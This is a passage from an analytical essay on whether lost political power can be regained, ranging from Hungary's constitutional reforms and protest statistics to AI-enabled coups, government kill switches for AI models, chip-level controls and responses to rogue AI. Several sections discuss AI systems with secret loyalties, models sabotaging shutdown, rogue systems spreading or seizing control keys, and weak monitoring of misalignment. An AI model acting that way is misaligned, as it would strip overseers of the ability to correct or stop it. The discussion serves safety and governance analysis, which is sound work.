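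Whether these measures make Tisza itself harder to remove matters more for permanence than whether they are fair, and their effects are mixed. The term limit makes Magyar's own rule less durable because it binds him too. But it also bars Orbán, the opposition's best-known politician, from becoming prime minister, and regimes that entrench themselves often bar their strongest rival. This case is milder because Fidesz can still compete under another leader and Orbán had already declined his seat in parliament. Removing the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, both Fidesz loyalists, also removed two checks on the majority. Whether those checks return depends on how independent the successors are.

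### Making the next two-thirds harder to win

Tisza says it wants to give up the kind of two-thirds majority it has been using. Its head of legal affairs, Márton Melléthei-Barna, promised a more proportional electoral law within two years, which would make a single party unlikely to win such a majority again. He also called the president's removal a one-off, according to Népszava's *Melléthei-Barna Márton szerint másfél-két éven belül jön az új választási törvény* (2026).

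On 4 December 2026 Magyar opened the process of writing a new constitution. Molnár (2026), in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*, describes the draft plan, under which a body of 40 members would assist the government. The governing party would nominate ten members, opposition parties in parliament six, and parties outside parliament four. Civic groups would nominate seven, law faculties and research institutes ten, and the bar association, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor one each. Citizens can comment on the plan until 15 January. Magyar expects the work to take about a year, with a referendum on the result. He says the next election will take place under new rules.

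A more proportional electoral system would protect Hungary from another party that wins half the vote and rewrites all the rules, but it would also protect whatever constitution is in force when the system is introduced. If the new constitution contains a bad rule, or one that quietly favours Tisza, a future majority will find it much harder to remove than Tisza found Fidesz's rules. A party that writes the constitution with two-thirds of the seats, and then makes two-thirds nearly unreachable, has locked in its own work. The referendum and the mixed drafting body reduce this danger, provided that they have real influence over the text. Illik (2026) reported in *„Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni”* that more than 50 specialists had asked in an August letter for a working group to settle how the process should run, and were still waiting for an answer in October. The head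 of one of the groups behind the letter said Hungary needed a constitution that the losers of the next election would also regard as theirs.

### Removing the rulers and removing the rules

Fidesz lost office even though it controlled the rules of political competition and most of the media. This is less surprising than it seemed to observers who thought Orbán could not be removed. At the 3.4% yearly rate of election defeat estimated earlier for incumbents in existing autocracies, about 43% would lose office within sixteen years.

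Undoing the rules was a much closer thing. The July amendment had six votes to spare. With a few seats fewer, Magyar would still have become prime minister, but he would have faced a hostile president until 2029, a prosecutor with a mandate until 2034 and an electoral law he couldn't change, much like the Polish government that took office in 2023. To see what difference this makes, suppose that an opposition has a 40% chance of winning each election, and that one win in four reaches two-thirds. With elections every four years, the average wait for a new government is 10 years, while the average wait for a government that can rewrite the rules is 40. (These figures are invented, but any two-thirds requirement creates a gap of this kind.)

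Fidesz's rules also had a flaw that a more careful ruler could avoid. They favoured whichever party was largest, and any two-thirds majority in parliament could change them. Under a constitution that only Fidesz could amend, like the one imagined earlier with AI systems to enforce it, winning a landslide would not have let Tisza change the rules.

The case is also only a partial test of the thesis, because Fidesz never controlled every means of reversal. This was partly clear before the vote, when Magyar was on the ballot, independent journalists were publishing and the EU was withholding money. It was harder to know beforehand whether officials would count the votes honestly and whether the police would not interfere. Orbán needed investors, European funds and a believable election victory more than he needed certainty of winning. A ruler who could do without all three would have had much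 less reason to leave those means of reversal open.

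## Soldiers, surveillance and protest: statistical evidence

Hungary's police and soldiers never had to choose between Orbán and the voters, because he conceded on election night. Many dictators have lost power because some of their own soldiers or police sided against them. Researchers have counted how dictators fell and how often mass protest succeeded, and a few have tried to measure how surveillance affects protest.

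### Who removes dictators

Svolik examined how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. *The political economy of ending tyranny* reports his results for the 303 remaining dictators whose manner of exit he could establish.

| How the dictator lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
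| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six dictators for every one who fell to an uprising, which is why Svolik's model centres on the ruler's allies. The army and police also affect the removals in the next two rows, because a crowd can rarely force out a ruler whose troops are willing to shoot. Foreign armies and lone assassins, however, can remove a ruler whose own forces stay loyal.

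Suppose a dictator has a 5% chance each year of losing power by one of the routes in the table, in the proportions shown there. If his forces could never turn on him or stand aside, only the routes in the last two rows would remain. His yearly risk would drop to about 0.6%, and the average wait for his removal would grow from 20 years to 168. This crude estimate leaves out natural death and elections, and it assumes that foreign enemies and assassins would try no harder once the other routes had closed.

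The count also tracks individual rulers, and a coup often replaces the ruler but leaves the regime in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded when and how whole regimes ended and what came next, across 4,587 country-years between 1946 and 2010. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that coups make up a shrinking share of exits from autocracy and popular protest a growing one, and they attribute part of the shift to the end of the Cold War. Protest is also more likely than a coup to return influence to a population, so its prospects matter more here than the number of coups would suggest.

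### How often protest works

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. By the usual definition, a campaign succeeds if it achieves its aim within a year of its peak. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded and another 16% had limited success, compared with 26% and 12% of the violent ones.

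Chenoweth argues that large movements win by persuading people the government relies on to stop cooperating. Serbian security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Chenoweth thinks such participation and defections have mattered much more than the behaviour of foreign governments.

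The effect of defections is hard to measure, because soldiers also desert a government that is already losing. Defection and a movement's success would therefore be strongly correlated even if some of the defections changed nothing. In one of the failed cases, Bahrain's monarchy crushed a nonviolent movement in 2011 with the help of Saudi troops and of police it had recruited abroad, who had few ties to the protesters. That is about as close as a ruler has come to having human enforcers who don't care whom they are facing.

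About 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. The exit rate also depends on the number of attempts, and 96 nonviolent campaigns began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade. If a third of the 96 succeed, that makes 32 successes, while 60 campaigns with a success rate of one half would have produced 30. So it is quite possible that protest brings down as many governments per decade as it used to, even though more campaigns fail.

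Chenoweth doubts that the decline means regimes have become harder to remove. Before 2019, Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan looked immovable, and after a movement toppled it, observers decided that it had been weak all along. Anyone arguing that disempowerment by AI would be permanent has to avoid the same circular reasoning. Chenoweth attributes the decline more to changes in the movements. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and recent movements have relied more on demonstrations and less on strikes and other disruption.

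These two explanations are harder to separate than Chenoweth allows, because a government partly determines the size of the movement against it. A government that had learned to find organisers early and split movements from within would also face smaller crowds, and would leave people with few tactics other than demonstrations.

### A disputed dataset

The best-known result in this field comes from an earlier book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and concluded that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. Activists and journalists have cited the book ever since, but its statistics are now in some doubt.

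Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the eight regressions behind Chenoweth and Stephan's claim that nonviolence has an advantage, and got the same estimates. But in three of them, Chenoweth and Stephan had marked the advantage as highly significant based on a joint test that included the number of participants. On its own, the advantage was not significant in those three. The joint test made some sense, since they think nonviolence works largely by attracting bigger crowds, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how firm the result was.

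Dworschak worries more about campaigns that nobody recorded. A peaceful movement that fades away may leave almost no record, whereas a failed insurgency leaves deaths and news coverage. Fabrice Lehoucq searched South America for omitted cases and found 13. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those 11 had succeeded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding.

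Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, saying that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results in its own favour and that modest changes to the models make nonviolence's advantage disappear. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. In *Data Projects*, Chenoweth lists an August 2026 working paper with Stephan in whose title they call the evidence "surprisingly strong".

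The absolute success rate of campaigns matters more to the question of permanence than whether peaceful methods outperform violent ones, and missing failures affect that rate too. If 51 of 100 recorded campaigns succeeded and another 50 failed unrecorded, the true rate would be 34%. Even the lower figure covers only discontented populations that managed to start a campaign. The dataset omits cases where a government stopped a campaign from forming, which might be what surveillance does best.

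### Why discontent stays hidden

In *Now Out of Never*, a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran explained why such campaigns so often fail to form. People who fear a government hide their opinion of it, so discontented people underestimate how many others share their view. Each also has a threshold, the number of people who must already be protesting before she joins.

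Suppose each person in a group of ten will join a protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first person protests alone, the second then joins, then the third, until all ten are protesting. If the second person were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, nobody would join the first protester, who would go home. The two groups are almost equally discontented, but only the first produces a revolution.

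Nobody, including the ruler, could have told these groups apart in advance. In December 1989 Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a rally in Bucharest to show that people supported him. Part of the crowd began to jeer, and he fled the capital the next day.

Kuran's account also suggests that a government with good information could stay in power without reducing discontent, as long as it kept people from learning about the first protester or deterred the second. Evidence from China is consistent with both tactics.

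In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services soon after they appeared, then checked later which ones had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticized the state were no more likely to disappear than other posts. Censors concentrated on posts about events that might prompt collective action, and deleted many of them even when the writer supported the government.

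In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu studied Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance and found that arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while the provision of public goods fell. Surveillance can make repression cheaper than winning people over with better services. Suppose that 1,000 people in a county are discontented and that ten of them would organise a protest. Officials who can't identify the ten might spend 1 unit on better services for each of the 1,000, or 1,000 units in total. If surveillance identifies the ten and each arrest costs 20 units, repression costs 200.

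So the people who lost out included many who had never thought of protesting. The government had provided them with services partly because it didn't know whether they were discontented. Officials can use this kind of surveillance to identify discontented people, who remain as uncertain about one another as before.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on protest also comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined data on 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with data on nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial-recognition AI.

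Beraja and colleagues found that security agencies in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) bought more of this technology in the quarter after local unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. They therefore used the weather, which police purchases cannot affect. On days when unrest broke out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict where else it would occur. Beraja and colleagues tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI.

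An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely places differ) in past purchases of the AI cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the two together cut that effect by at least half. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With all the control variables included, the published standard errors are compatible with a cut of about 2% to 54%. Police forces also don't acquire AI at random, so places with a lot of it may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for this and found no such effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, or from a history of unrest, which makes it more likely that the police technology itself was responsible.

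Censorship could also distort these results, because the unrest data come from news reports. If censors suppressed more reports in places with more surveillance, unrest would seem to fall even if only the reporting had fallen. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally left news of local unrest alone, perhaps because the central government learns from it what local officials would prefer to hide. This seems to conflict with the finding that censors delete posts about collective action, though they may treat newspapers and social media differently. A better reply is that the effect looks similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

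A cut of one quarter could matter for permanence because local unrest threatens a national government mainly when it spreads. If a regime falls only when four cities rise at the same time, and surveillance independently reduces each city's chance of rising by a quarter, the chance that all four rise drops by about two-thirds. However, many of the events in the data were requests for aid or threats of a boycott, and the technology might do less against a movement with millions of members than against a small one.

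A year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. Government spending on repression also funded better tools that other governments could then buy. Within two years of winning a contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, AI firms had produced about 49% more software and were three times as likely to have started exporting.

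Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data also can't be used to estimate an exit rate, because the Communist Party governed throughout the period they studied.

### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The paper draws the conclusion these statistics suggest, that if AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, nobody would be left whose refusal could stop a ruler or a plotter. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of government or a company's chief executive, or they might have a secret loyalty that somebody had trained into them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

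Replacing soldiers with AI would also reduce the number of separate decisions to obey or refuse. In a hypothetical case, a ruler orders 100 army units to fire on a crowd, each commander has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one open refusal is enough to stop the operation. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.6%. If the same AI model controls all 100 units and has a 5% chance of refusing, the units all obey or all refuse together, so the chance that all obey is 95%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are far from independent and the real difference is smaller. Copies of one model given the same order would still behave much more alike than human officers.

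No dataset contains a case of enforcement without people. Even in the Chinese study, officers interpreted the software's findings and made the arrests. The inference therefore combines a historical claim with a prediction. Decades of coups and uprisings provide good evidence that rulers have fallen when enforcers refused orders, however the dispute over nonviolence is resolved. The claim that machines would not refuse is a prediction about how people will build them.

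Partial automation could even help the ruler's opponents for a while, because a strike by a few hundred technicians who maintain the police systems might do what once took thousands of deserters.

### Systems built to refuse

AI enforcers could refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers and governments build systems that obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and some developers have published similar rules. In its document on Claude's character, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, and gives the example of soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and forbids it, without exception, to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the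 company's models should behave, rules out using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

If such rules held, the uniformity of AI systems would work against the ruler, because every unit would refuse at once. A model that refused unlawful orders 99% of the time would stop the operation in the example about as reliably as 100 independent commanders who each refused 5% of the time. Real commanders would probably be less reliable than that, because they watch one another and so do not decide independently. They can also be swayed by fear for their families or hope of promotion, which would not affect the model.

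Obedience to the law would not be enough, however. Fidesz used a two-thirds majority to entrench itself legally in Hungary, and AI systems that followed the law would have enforced all of its rules. They might also have enforced the law against the people who brought down other regimes, because civil disobedience is illegal by definition. The Serbian police who held their fire in 2000 judged an order for themselves. To reproduce that, developers would have to give AI systems some sense of which orders are *illegitimate*. Anthropic's document suggests considering whether the process is fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly. Reasonable people apply such tests differently, as the argument over President Sulyok's removal showed, and a population might not want machines to decide for it what is legitimate.

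The stronger objection is that whoever controls the systems can change the rules. A ruler who wants a more obedient human army has to spend years replacing its officers, and every appointment may alarm those who remain. With AI, he needs only one new version, which could reach every unit overnight. Anthropic's document applies to the company's general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fit it, and Anthropic expects to revise it. Publishing the rules also doesn't prove that a model will follow them, since one with a secret loyalty could comply until a critical moment and then break them.

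Developers could build systems that resist any change to their own rules. This would hinder a usurper, but it would also prevent everyone else from correcting mistakes in training, which is why Anthropic asks Claude not to resist correction. The alternative is to require several bodies, such as a court, an opposition party and an outside inspector, to all approve each new version before an army may use it. Without a safeguard like this, a ruler would need the cooperation of only the engineers and executives who can alter the model, rather than thousands of soldiers, and that group would be small enough for the ruler to know each member.

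## Who can switch AI systems off today

The engineers who can alter an AI model can stop it, and so can the different companies that control what it needs to run: chips, a building to house them, electricity and a connection to its users. These companies are few and mostly well known, so a government that wants a model stopped knows which ones to contact.

### The companies behind a running model

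The AI chip supply chain starts in the Netherlands, where ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits onto chips. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, though Google, the largest single owner of that power, relies mainly on chips it designs itself.

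These companies could slow the growth of AI, but none of them can stop a model that is already running. TSMC makes the core of an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so deliveries would continue for roughly four months after TSMC stopped production. Chips already in data centres would keep running. If 10% of those failed each year and nobody could replace them, half would still be working after six and a half years. Halting chip production is therefore a slow means of reversal, but a dominant side that planned to rule for generations would still have to control the factories.

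The owner of a data centre can act much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so either the developer or the cloud company can shut a model down.

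The remaining 29% is still a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that most of the world's capacity goes to other users. If so, the 29% comes to at least 3.5 million H100s, twice what OpenAI used. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, which means that many smaller and less visible sites could run one.

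### Who may order a halt

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

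The department used export law, which nobody had enforced before to control access to an AI model. It sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. It is uncertain whether this was lawful. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a model a prompt and gets a reply.

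The order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed it. Colgan and colleagues consider a case in which the developer could not or would not act. They assume that officials have identified the hardware the system runs on, and that the system is only moderately dangerous, because in a worse emergency officials might disregard the legal obstacles. They conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the system's power fast enough. The realistic route is a court order to the data centre's operator, which takes time. Disconnecting the site from the grid is an unreliable fallback, because backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

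Before that point, the developer, the cloud company and the network operators would each have had a chance to intervene. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating these as independent safeguards, because a capable and hostile system would try to make them all fail together. The four routes back to influence in the earlier illustration had the same weakness.

American companies don't have to keep the ability to switch their models off, but a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would require it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill would let the secretary of homeland security order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown, and that companies could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The bill covers incidents such as a model's unintended conduct killing ten or more people, or a model sabotaging a lawful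 shutdown instruction.

Britain's government rejected a similar proposal in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model at home would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), quoting the BBC). The argument is reasonable for a country that hosts few of the leading models, but weaker for the United States, whose companies own most of the chips.

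### Few switches and few hands

A shutdown is easier to carry out when fewer owners control the computing power. Suppose that a shutdown works only if every owner obeys, and that each has an independent 95% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 77% with five owners but only 8% with fifty. However, concentration also makes the switches easier to capture, because five boards are easier to buy or threaten than fifty.

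The June order shows how hard it can be to tell a safety measure from an abuse. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic said the test had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

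Even if the government was right about the danger, it had milder options. Mythos 5 came back with access limited to about 100 vetted American institutions, and *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) argues that officials should try such steps before a global shutdown. The department lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks but said it could reimpose them. European users had lost both models and had no say in the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called the department's power to impose such restrictions a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

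TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* describes a dilemma of institutional design. A shutdown power becomes a political or commercial weapon if too few people hold it, and nobody can use it in time if too many share it. Suppose, for example, an official has a 90% chance of ordering a shutdown when one is needed and a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive one.

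| Who must agree to a shutdown | Needed shutdown happens | Abusive shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 3% |
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree is better in both respects than relying on one, but only if the three decide independently. If one ruler appoints them all, the country is again relying on one person, as in the first row.

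A government could also abuse a shutdown selectively, switching off the models that its opponents, journalists and courts rely on and leaving its own running. Computing power would then no longer be a means of reversal, because the dominant side would be using it to close off the other means.

### Controls built into chips

Every method so far requires officials to know where a system is running and to reach somebody there who will act. Some proposals would build control into the chip instead. In the mildest version, chips would report their location so that governments could track them and detect smuggling. In a stronger version, a chip would stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence.

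Such a licence could reach chips outside the five big companies, even in countries that refused to help. It would apply only to new chips. But if the world's stock of chips doubled every year, those made before the licence took effect would be only an eighth of the total after three years.

The stronger version also has the largest drawback, because whoever held the licensing keys could disable everyone else's AI without soldiers or a court order. That would make the keys one of the most valuable targets in the world for theft or seizure. The near-permanent institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagined would have to keep rivals from building military capabilities, and licensed chips would make that much easier. A hostile AI system might also try to get the keys. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) raises this objection to a much smaller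 device, a kill switch inside a defensive AI tool, because the AI that the tool was fighting might discover the switch and use it.

Dividing the keys among several governments would reduce the danger, as in the table above, but would also give each government a reason to worry that the others might collude. Location reporting is much less worth capturing, since whoever captured it would learn where the chips were but could not turn them off.

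### Stopping AI that nobody controls

In a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer considered a more extreme case, in which an AI system threatens human life on a large scale and has spread around the world or is about to. He assessed three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

| Response | Intended effect | Side effects | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
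| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Widespread damage to power grids, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings may shield the computers |
| Shutting down the internet | The AI can't easily spread or coordinate | Disruption to finance, public safety and industry | Too many connections, many of them abroad |
| Specialised AI tools | Deprive the AI of computing power, or delete it | The tools may themselves escape control | Nobody has built such tools |

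The pulse is strongest over only a fairly small area beneath each explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth of its strength, and nobody can find out how much damage would remain except by setting off a real pulse. The explosions would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions beforehand. People might also need the destroyed electronics to fight whatever survived of the AI.

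The internet has no central switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. The United States has an advantage in one part of the system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the directory's main servers are headquartered there. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but Vermeer doubts that this would hinder a capable AI as much as it would hinder people. An internet shutdown would also only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet.

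Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though he calls them highly speculative. One kind would spread widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another would hunt the system down and delete it. This second kind might lose if it had little independence, but giving it enough to win might put it beyond human control. However, its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to take computing power where it could.

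Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore all the more important. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials. Many likewise said that current capabilities would not be enough against a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they might have lost valuable time finding out who was responsible.

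This is bleak evidence about one situation, but it doesn't show that people can't stop the AI systems they use now. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and says these would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets. He also considers only what one country could do at short notice, and countries that had agreed on a plan beforehand would have more options.

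### Stopping a system and living without it

People who are able to stop an AI system may not be able to bear the consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Dependence also means that people need more evidence before they act. Suppose that a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm and a shutdown would do 1. Officials who weigh the two should shut the system down once they think a catastrophe is more than 10% likely. If the country comes to depend on the system and a shutdown would do 5 units of harm, they should wait until the chance exceeds 50%, and by then it may be too late.

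The best-documented attempt to withdraw a deployed model is the US military's effort to replace Claude. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out (Ma, 2026).

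Until shortly before then, Claude was the only AI model approved for classified settings. A Pentagon official told Fortune (2026) that the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much it might depend on one supplier. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, who leads the department's AI work, expected that it would take over a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes military users who stalled on replacing Claude and others who prepared to return to it once the dispute ended.

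The six months ended in late August. On 11 September, officials expected to finish moving all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion later in September.

The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, which it had strong reasons to drop, while it was fighting a war. This is good evidence that a large institution can change AI suppliers, but much weaker evidence that one could do without AI, because other companies' models took over Claude's work and the Pentagon could keep using Claude during the transition. Neither would have been possible if every supplier's models had become unsafe at the same time.

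The case also bears on the hope that AI companies will act as a check on governments. Anthropic withheld its cooperation, much as an officer might refuse an order, and the company was hard to replace for a few months. But its refusal gave it leverage only until the Pentagon had another supplier.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was sudden but mild, because both models were new, all of Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. A company could test its readiness by switching off its AI for a day, which would be far less disruptive than discovering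 problems in an emergency.

### Promises to accept shutdown

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published that month for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it shows how the company wants its models to behave rather than how they currently do. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

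Governments have promised less. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Even a firm agreement of this kind would not settle which humans were in control.

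A promise to accept shutdown matters most if a model might otherwise resist. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

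If METR is right, people can rely on today's off switches partly because today's models could do little to prevent their use. The switches will become less reliable as models become more capable, unless safeguards improve at least as quickly. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and after seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The people who hold the switches might therefore not learn in time that they have a reason to use them.

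## Skills lost while using AI: field studies and a mathematical model

A country that can switch off its AI systems still needs people who can do the work those systems did. Whether it has them depends partly on what happens to people's skills after they hand tasks to machines. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of a skill that a person once had, and calls the remedy straightforward in principle, since people can go back to practising. Whether disempowerment is permanent depends more on how quickly people can regain a skill than on how much of it they lose. Losing a skill that returns in a month hardly lowers the exit rate, but if the skill takes two generations to return, a brief chance to regain power could pass before anyone could use it.

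### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. The software was used only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did many examinations without it.

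In roughly three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the published objections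 and notes that the detection of advanced adenomas didn't significantly decline.

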